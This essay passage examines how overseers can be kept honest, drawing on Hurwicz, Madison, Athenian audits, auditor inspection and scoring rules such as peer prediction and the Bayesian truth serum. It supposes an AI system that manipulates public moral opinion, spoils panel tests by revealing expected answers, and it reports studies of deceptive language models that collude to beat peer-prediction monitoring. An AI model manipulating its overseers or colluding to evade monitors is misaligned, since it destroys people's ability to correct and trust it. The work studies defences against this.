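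He puts more weight on people he calls intervenors, whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have enough power or public respect to discourage it in others. He says well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them. He thinks such people exist, though they may be rare. In his terms, Glaucon assumed that all guardians were intervenors.

Integrity protects a judge well against bribes, because an honest person can usually recognise a bribe and refuse it, but it protects her much less against a slanted dossier. An honest judge who believes a false account of the prisons may enforce her mistake more firmly than a corrupt one would, and her reputation will encourage others to go along with it. Plato's test comes closer to what a government would need, since it includes resistance to argument. But the abolitionists could not have persuaded a guardian whom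 no argument can move.

### Voters, careers and a circle of guards

Elections can end the chain even if there are no intervenors. In Hurwicz's example, the officials who enforce a safety law are corrupt, and so are their supervisors, but the supervisors hold elected office. Voters can throw the supervisors out, so the supervisors have a reason to make the officials do their jobs. The voters are the top-level guardians, although the officials at the bottom are also supposed to guard the voters. This check requires free elections and what Hurwicz calls "an aroused public".

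Voters have good reason to respond when the failure of a safety law endangers them. They have less reason when the harm falls on people or animals who can't vote, as it did on the people enslaved in the West Indies. And if the AI system has made most voters care less about prisoners, they may approve of a minister who certifies harsher prisons as moral progress, and freely use their votes to reward the corruption.

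Ambition can also motivate officials to expose corruption. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors, who in turn passed on a share. Unelected higher judicial officials ran a sting that led to arrests. He thinks they probably acted out of self-interest, because the operation helped their careers and protected them from blame. This kind of check requires someone outside the ring who can recognise the offence and will gain from exposing it. Everyone agrees that bribery is an offence, but a prosecutor would find it harder to build a career on showing that a popular change in moral opinion came about in the wrong way.

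Hurwicz's last arrangement is a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3, so three people are enough for everyone to be watched. But his claim that this works assumes that watching someone makes them honest. Three thieves could also form a circle, each keeping quiet about the one he watches. Earlier in the lecture, Hurwicz says that even a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing by obeying the law if everyone else is breaking it.

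The circle can fail even if the guards are honest. If an AI system has convinced all three that the treasure is safe in another room, each will report that the others are doing their job. Their errors have a common cause, so a fourth guard with the same belief wouldn't help.

### Setting rivals against each other

The writers of the US Constitution tried to make guards less likely to cooperate. In *Federalist* 51 (1788), James Madison argued that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", with each branch of government having the means and the motive to resist the others. He also wanted members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing members of the other branches, and not to depend on them for pay. He allowed an exception for judges, partly because permanent tenure would soon remove any feeling of dependence on whoever had appointed them.

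A 1974 case supports him. President Nixon refused to give a prosecutor tape recordings of his White House conversations. The Supreme Court ruled against Nixon 8–0, and he had appointed three of those eight justices. He resigned just over two weeks later.

Rivals check each other well if each gains by exposing the other and has its own way of finding things out. If they share an AI adviser, they still gain by exposing each other, but their sources are less independent. Suppose the system leaves solitary confinement out of the prison dossier. An opposition politician who wants to embarrass the ministry asks her assistant what is missing, but the assistant is the same system and finds nothing. She still has a reason to telephone a prison guard or visit a former inmate, which three friendly guardians in a circle might never do. Rivalry can therefore still help uncover missing facts. It helps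 much less when a change in values affects both sides, because neither gains by raising an issue that no voter cares about.

### Accounts and lots in Athens

Athens relied heavily on checking officials after they had left office. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, which Aristotle or one of his pupils wrote in the fourth century BC, describes ten auditors, drawn by lot, who examined an outgoing official's accounts and brought him before a court. If the jurors found that he had taken bribes, he owed ten times the amount. For a few days afterwards, any citizen could bring a further complaint by writing it on a tablet and giving it to an official who sat in the marketplace. According to the orator Aeschines, an official awaiting his review couldn't leave the country or make a will.

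Aeschines had faced this review himself. He helped to negotiate a peace with Philip of Macedon in 346 BC, and his rival Demosthenes used the review to accuse him of taking Philip's money. The case came to trial in 343, by which time the jurors could see how badly the peace had turned out for Athens. They acquitted him, by thirty votes according to a later ancient account, and historians still disagree about whether he was guilty.

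When officials are reviewed after leaving office, people know more about the results of their decisions, and the officials have less power to punish critics. Such a review also depends on witnesses who remember what happened and an accuser who is willing to speak. An AI system doesn't automatically leave office at the end of a term. Unless the government switches it off or replaces it before the review, it can keep influencing the jurors while they judge its performance.

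Athens also drew lots to protect its juries from bribery. The same text names Anytus, a general who had lost the fort of Pylos in about 409 BC, as the first person to bribe a jury. Jurors then sat in the same court for a year, which made them easy to find. Later, officials assigned jurors to courts by lot on the morning of the trial.

Drawing jurors by lot made corruption about twelve times as expensive. The city had a pool of about 6,000 jurors, and 501 might hear an important case. Someone who knew which jurors would sit could buy a majority by bribing 251. If he had to bribe people before the draw, and everyone else would vote against him, he would need about 3,000 people, half the pool, to have an even chance of a majority.

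Making a jury twelve times as expensive to bribe deters a briber, but it does little against an AI system that already talks to everyone in the jury pool. If the system can shift public opinion, a random draw will produce a jury that fairly represents the shifted public.

### Inspecting the inspectors

Companies choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, so auditors have a reason to please them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. The board's inspectors visit the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. They review selected audits to see whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion.

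The board reported serious deficiencies of this kind in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% of those it reviewed in 2024. A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, without these inspections, nobody would have known about the failures.

After poor inspection results, the accounting firm KPMG acted much as Juvenal expected the wife to act. It hired people from the board, and some of them passed on confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff used the lists to improve their paperwork before the inspections. In 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty. The inspections, like the Athenian draw, had relied on those being judged not knowing the selection in advance.

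The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members, the president appoints the commissioners with the Senate's consent, and voters elect the president and the senators. So even this technical system of oversight ends with the public. Inspectors also need a written standard to compare an auditor's work against. If one AI system had drafted both the audit and the inspector's checklist, both might miss the same fault, though an inspector could still go to a warehouse and count the stock. An inspector of moral certifiers could likewise confirm that an auditor had visited the prisons she wrote about, but would have no comparable way to check whether those prisons had improved morally.

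Two states passed laws on independent AI auditors in 2026, but these auditors will certify compliance with safety and other legal rules rather than judge values. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) found no such duty in the similar California and New York laws. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though the pay can't depend on the findings, and the audit provisions don't require a state body to approve the choice. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has published and followed its own plan for managing catastrophic risks. From 2029, California's auditor law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires auditors to register with a state agency before they check the controls that AI companies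 need to comply with state law. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, but it must also tell the public that registration is not an endorsement. A companion bill would create a commission to set standards for these audits, with the governor appointing five of its seven members, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which analyses the bill as it stood in June. Under these rules, an auditor could find a company fully compliant even if its AI had changed what the public thinks is right.

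### Rules for changing the standard

Everyone in these arrangements enforces a standard that somebody else set. A 2026 proposal would give an AI system a constitutional process for revising morality instead of a final moral standard. The system would protect the conditions people need to keep improving their moral views. It would maintain a minimum level of rights for everyone who already counts morally, leave room for groups with unpopular values, record the reasons for each revision, and avoid irreversible steps. People would do the reflecting themselves, unlike in Christiano's scheme, where simulated people do it for them.

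Within these limits, the system would divide its confidence among many moral theories. It would change this division only as much as new evidence required, so a modest discovery couldn't justify a large shift to a theory it favoured. Suppose it gives 50% to the view that insects don't matter morally, 30% to the view that they matter a little and 20% to the view that they matter as much as dogs. If evidence requires lowering the first figure to 40%, the smallest change (by a standard measure called relative entropy) keeps the other two in the same proportion, so they rise to 36% and 24%.

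The weakness is that somebody has to decide whether the evidence requires 40% or 45%. The formula takes that decision as given, and whoever makes it is a judge of value. The proposal would ban the AI system from manipulating the evidence and have independent validators check it. Those validators could be influenced too, so the regress would start again with them.

The constitution's fixed rules are also moral judgements. If Parliament had written it in 1800, "everyone who already counts morally" might have excluded the people enslaved in the West Indies. A rule against irreversible steps could also cause trouble, since most people now want abolition to be irreversible. The proposal still has an advantage over a certificate that is supposed to be right every December, because it allows for mistakes and provides a way to reverse them.

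### What still helps when everyone has the same adviser

A lottery would be more useful for measuring an AI system's influence on moral views than for choosing a jury. Suppose 2,000 people want to use the new system, and a public draw gives half of them access now and the other half access a year later. By December, 30% of the first group want to ban insect farming, compared with 25% of the second. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 4 points less than 5% of the time, so the system probably changed some minds. The second group's views would provide a measured baseline in place of a simulated one. The comparison requires a fair draw and an honest count, but not a wise or incorruptible judge. It would miss any influence that reached both groups, for instance through newspapers, and it can't show whether the change was for the better.

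Delay helps because the effect of a political chat mostly fades within months. If the panel voted in December and again in June, with no contact with the system in between, a campaign just before the first vote would have less effect on the second. The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution similarly delays any change in Congress's pay until voters have elected a new House of Representatives. Waiting also allows time for new evidence to emerge, as British abolitionists found between 1807 and 1823. But if the system can keep talking to the panel during the wait, delay gives it more time to influence the members.

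Public records can help even when everyone alive at the time has been misled, because later readers may have different values. In the 1830s British officials recorded slave owners' claims so they could pay out the £20 million in compensation for people the law had treated as property. Historians at University College London have since used those records to build a database of about 46,000 claims, which shows who profited from slavery. A government could publish the panel's dossier and the raw reports behind it, and leave printed copies with libraries in several countries. The AI system could still affect what went into the reports, but it couldn't quietly change them afterwards.

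Records are more useful if people can act on them. Suppose again that a sound panel has a 5% chance of becoming corrupted each year, but that people now have a 30% chance each year of noticing and repairing a corrupted one. In the long run, the panel will be sound about 86% of the time (0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05)). But an AI system that had influenced the public might reduce the chance of repair to 3%, and the panel would then be sound only about 38% of the time.

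If certificates expired, a bad one would lapse even if nobody noticed it was bad. A corrupted panel could still renew it, so the government might draw a new panel by lot for each renewal. But if officials had already used the certificate to justify executing prisoners or wiping out a species, neither measure could undo the harm, so a government that expects to make mistakes should not let certificates authorise irreversible acts.

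## Can judges be kept honest when nobody knows the right answer?

Expiry dates and new panels limit the harm a bad judge can do, but they don't give her a reason to study the evidence or to say what she thinks. Economists have studied this problem in monitors, people an employer pays to observe and report on others. A monitor may be lazy or dishonest without anyone noticing.

### Stealing from your own till

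*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who is too busy to count the till herself. She hires Bob to count it every night and tell her if it doesn't match the bills. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, or for finding none, he can report whichever result earns the bonus without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he says, he has no reason to lie, but he has no reason to count either.

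Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till now and then. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the till to know which answer will earn his wage. Employers already use tests like this. American airport security puts images of bombs on inspectors' screens, and police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see who hands them in.

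The formal model has a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. The owner secretly tells Friday to work with probability μ and to shirk otherwise. Robinson can rest or watch Friday, which takes effort worth 1. The owner pays Robinson 1/μ if he correctly reports work, 1/(1 − μ) if he correctly reports shirking, and nothing if he is wrong. If μ is 0.9, he gets about 1.11 for correctly reporting work and 10 for correctly reporting shirking.

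| What Robinson does | Expected pay | Value of rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches and reports what he sees | 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rests and always reports work | 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rests and always reports shirking | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 1 | 2 |

Robinson does equally well whether or not he watches, so he is willing to watch. If both payments were a tenth higher, he would prefer to watch, because he would get 2.2 from watching and 2.1 from not watching. The owner loses Friday's work on the one day in ten that she tests Robinson. She can test less often, but she then has to pay him more for catching a test. If she tests one day in a hundred (μ = 0.99), that payment is 100.

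Rahman published the argument in the *American Economic Review* in 2012, along with a general theorem that addresses the regress. Roughly, whatever people's preferences, an owner can get as close as she likes to the behaviour she wants if and only if some action, even if taken only occasionally, would make every departure from that behaviour detectable. A departure is detectable if it changes the probabilities of the reports and other signals she receives.

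The owner doesn't need to detect every departure from the monitoring. Suppose an auditor samples prison files instead of reading them all. If sampling changes the probabilities of her reports, the owner can use payments to discourage it. If it leaves those probabilities the same whatever anyone else does, it catches misconduct just as well as reading every file, and the owner can allow it. The auditor may then find a further shortcut, but if she has only finitely many options, she will eventually run out of them. The theorem assumes that payments can be as large as necessary.

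### When the monitor learns the secret

The scheme fails if Friday tells Robinson what the owner told him to do. Robinson can then give the right report without watching, and Friday can collect his wage without working. Rahman points out that neither has to cooperate, and he designs payments that give Friday a reason to mislead Robinson. But with only these two people, he can't stop Robinson from buying the secret. He says a second worker would make it possible to prevent such deals.

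In 1992 the economists Kaushik Basu, Sudipto Bhattacharya and Ajit Mishra studied chains of supervision in which an official caught taking a bribe can bribe the supervisor who caught him, and so on up the chain. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers guardians who have no ethical motives and can make corrupt deals with their neighbours in the chain. Suppose a report of misconduct would cost one guardian 100 and earn the next a reward of 20. Both do better if the first pays the second 60 to keep quiet. Strulovici concludes that monitoring is impossible in such a chain unless rewards or punishments are unlimited, and that "no one" guards the guardians. One of Hurwicz's incorruptible intervenors could break the chain of corrupt deals, but Strulovici assumes there aren't any.

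An AI system could spoil the tests used to check a citizens' panel without bribing anyone. If officials use it to prepare the test dossiers and panel members use the same system to help read them, it may recognise the tests and reveal the expected answers, intentionally or not.

### Scoring one opinion against another

Ann can test Bob because she knows whether she took the money, but a government can't secretly make society worse one year in ten to see whether the panel notices. So it needs a way to reward honest verdicts without knowing which verdict is right.

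In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) designed peer prediction, a method for product reviews and similar judgements that scores each rater against another rater's rating. They decided against having people rate the raters, as the technology news site Slashdot did, because they argued that this only moves the problem of motivating effort and honesty up one level.

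Rewarding people simply for agreeing would encourage them to hide unusual opinions. In Miller and colleagues' example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product pleases 85% of buyers and a bad one pleases 45%. A disappointed buyer should lower her opinion of the product but still think there is a 54% chance that the next buyer was pleased. If she were rewarded for agreeing with him, she would say that she was pleased.

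Peer prediction works out what her report implies about the other buyer, then scores that forecast:

1. She reports whether she was pleased or disappointed.
2. The organiser calculates the chance that another buyer was pleased. It is 71% if she reports being pleased and 54% if she reports being disappointed.
3. The organiser looks at the other buyer's report and gives her the logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to it.

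If she was disappointed and says so, her expected score is −0.69. If she claims to have been pleased, it is −0.75, because the forecast is then too optimistic. Honesty gives her the higher expected score, provided she expects the other buyer to be honest.

Honesty is an equilibrium because each buyer does best by being honest if the others are. But if every buyer claims to be pleased, whether or not they are, each scores ln 0.71, or about −0.34, which is better than the average of about −0.63 for honest buyers. The organiser also has to know the 85% and 45% figures. An online shop might estimate them from old reviews, but nobody has comparable figures for how often people approve of moral changes that are really improvements.

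### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, removed the need for the organiser to know such figures. His Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. It gives each answer an information score:

information score = log(actual frequency / predicted frequency)

The predicted frequency is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose 40% of a panel says that longer sentences were an improvement, but the predicted frequency was 25%. Those who gave this answer score ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. The other 60% gave an answer with a predicted frequency of 75%, so they score ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. Members also lose points for inaccurate predictions. If every member predicted 25%, each loses about 0.05.

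This favours honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. Someone who approves of longer prison sentences should generally expect more people to approve than someone who disapproves would. She therefore expects the group's average prediction to underestimate how common her view is, so she expects to score best by answering honestly. The argument assumes a large group whose members start with the same background beliefs, learn about the world in similar ways, and care only about their scores. A member who badly wants to end solitary confinement might accept a lower score to push the verdict her way.

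Some evidence about real people comes from a well-known 2012 survey, in which Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec asked over 2,000 academic psychologists about questionable research practices. They told some respondents that honest answers would increase a donation to charity, by an amount the truth serum determined. In this group 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the rest. The promise may have mattered more than the formula, since few respondents could have worked out for themselves that the formula rewarded honesty. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* lists other applications to artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts. Researchers can eventually check many of the forecasts and diagnoses, but they can't check a panel's moral verdict in this way.

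### Using the methods on AI

Researchers have recently begun to use these methods on language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to long written answers. A language model called the expert estimates how likely one AI was to give its answer, before and after seeing another AI's answer to the same question. The expert doesn't have to know the correct answer. The second AI's score is the natural logarithm of the later estimate minus that of the earlier one. If its answer raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.4, it scores 0.69.

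Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert was about a sixtieth of the model's size. It also worked better than rewarding the model with direct ratings from an AI judge about fifty times the expert's size. In separate tests, AI judges did worse than random guessing at assessing deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with size gaps of over 100 times.

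Qiu and colleagues explain why a weak expert can do surprisingly well using the example of a juror who hears from an informant. A juror who can't solve the case alone has to rely on the informant, so honest testimony helps her much more, and false testimony does more damage, than if she could solve it herself. The resulting difference in score between honest and false testimony makes deception easier to detect.

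These results are encouraging for factual oversight, but less so for moral judgement. The correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to accompany lower accuracy. A moral dispute about prisons is probably more like a humanities question than a mathematical one.

Peer prediction can also fail when too many participants deceive. In one test with four copies of a model, honest copies scored higher when only one copy was deceptive, but deceptive copies scored higher when they made up at least half the group. A much smaller expert resisted deception better, although results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion.

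Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use Prelec's truth serum to make a model less likely to agree with its user. They give the model a true-or-false question along with the user's opinion about the answer. The model responds 64 times, each time giving an answer and predicting what percentage of people would say "true". The researchers treat the 64 responses as a group of respondents and reward each response with its truth-serum score, without telling the model the correct answer.

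After training, the model changed 4% of its answers under pressure from the user, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The test set had only 100 questions, and the researchers trained each version of the model once. The improvement disappeared when they removed the reward for good predictions. If all 64 responses confidently give the same answer and predict that the others will too, each scores zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. The model then learns nothing from them.

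Mytsyk and colleagues say their method draws out what a model believes, which may be wrong. They also cite a 2026 warning that polling models and taking the most common answer can amplify shared misconceptions. Accuracy rose in their experiment because the model had often known the answer but abandoned it under pressure. Honesty would not have helped on questions where the model was sincerely wrong.

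### Honest and corrupted

The truth serum rewards a judge only for honesty, which means reporting the opinion she really holds, even if the AI system corrupted her before she formed it.

Suppose 25% of the panel thought last year that longer solitary confinement was an improvement. The AI system then uses misleading statistics to persuade more members, one at a time, until 40% think so. Members don't know about one another's conversations, so they still predict 25%. Those who report the implanted opinion score 0.47, while those the system failed to persuade score −0.22 if they report their own view. The truth serum hasn't malfunctioned, because the persuaded members really do think longer solitary confinement is better. If everyone learned about the campaign and predicted 40%, both opinions would score zero, so the implanted one would still carry no penalty.

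Peer prediction has a similar weakness. If the system has given two members the same mistaken belief, each one's answer helps to predict the other's. A scoring method based on such connections can't determine from the answers alone whether the members observed the same fact or talked to the same chatbot.

A surprisingly common answer could at least serve as a warning. If approval of solitary confinement is 15 points higher than members predicted, officials could ask what has changed and look at the members' conversations. But people may have held that opinion for years and kept quiet. Many early opponents of a cruel practice must have been surprised to learn how many others agreed with them, and so must some people with ugly prejudices. Officials couldn't tell from the gap alone whether opinions had changed or had been hidden, so they would still need the tests for corruption discussed earlier.

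Rewarding honesty is still useful, because comparing people with and without access to an AI system measures its influence on their opinions only if both groups say what they think. If members hide opinions they expect officials to dislike, the comparison could miss a large shift.

### Could agreed moral cases serve as tests?

One could try to bring back Ann's method by planting the disguised moral cases suggested earlier, such as France's restoration of slavery, and paying members for judging them correctly. Members wouldn't know which cases were tests, so they would have a reason to read every case carefully.

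However, the payments would create a new problem. Ann pays Bob to find out a fact when he reports a mismatch, but officials would be paying a panel member who condemns the restoration of slavery to match the verdict they have written down. If she can't tell which cases are tests, her safest strategy is to guess what officials would say about every case, including the real ones. Payments meant to keep her honest could therefore lead her to repeat the government's opinions, which the AI system may have influenced.

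It would be safer to pay members for getting facts right than for their verdicts. Officials could ask how many prisoners were in solitary confinement at the end of the year, or insert an obvious error in a table and reward anyone who reports it. This would closely resemble Rahman's contract and would show whether members had done the reading. Officials could also use moral cases with agreed answers, but only for diagnosis, with no money depending on the responses.

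Diagnosis works if the corruption affects how a member judges the planted cases. Suppose flattery and fatigue have made her careless, and she misjudges one planted case in five. Given ten such cases, she would misjudge at least one about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). But the test would not detect a change confined to her views on disputed questions such as insect farming.

People can agree more easily on which of two outcomes is worse than on whether a whole reform was good. Officials could split the panel at random and give both halves the same dossier about an invented year, except that in one version 400 more prisoners die of neglect. People who disagree about prisons could still agree that these deaths should lower the score. If the two halves give similar scores, the members either haven't noticed the deaths or don't care about them. The planted harm would have to be serious, because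 small gaps can arise by chance. With 50 members in each half and a standard deviation of 4 points in individual scores, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 1 point about one time in five.

Someone would still have to certify that the planted cases were settled. Officials could invite groups that disagree about most things and let any one of them veto a case, so that nobody has to defer to a single expert. If five groups each independently veto a fifth of the proposals, about a third survive (0.8^5). Officials could then seal the surviving cases before switching the AI system on. But they would have to choose the groups, and a bad choice could lead them to certify a wrong answer as settled. In Britain in 1750, the panel members who failed such a test might have been the few who objected to the slave trade. Anyone who fails should therefore have a chance to explain her answer before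 officials remove her from the panel.
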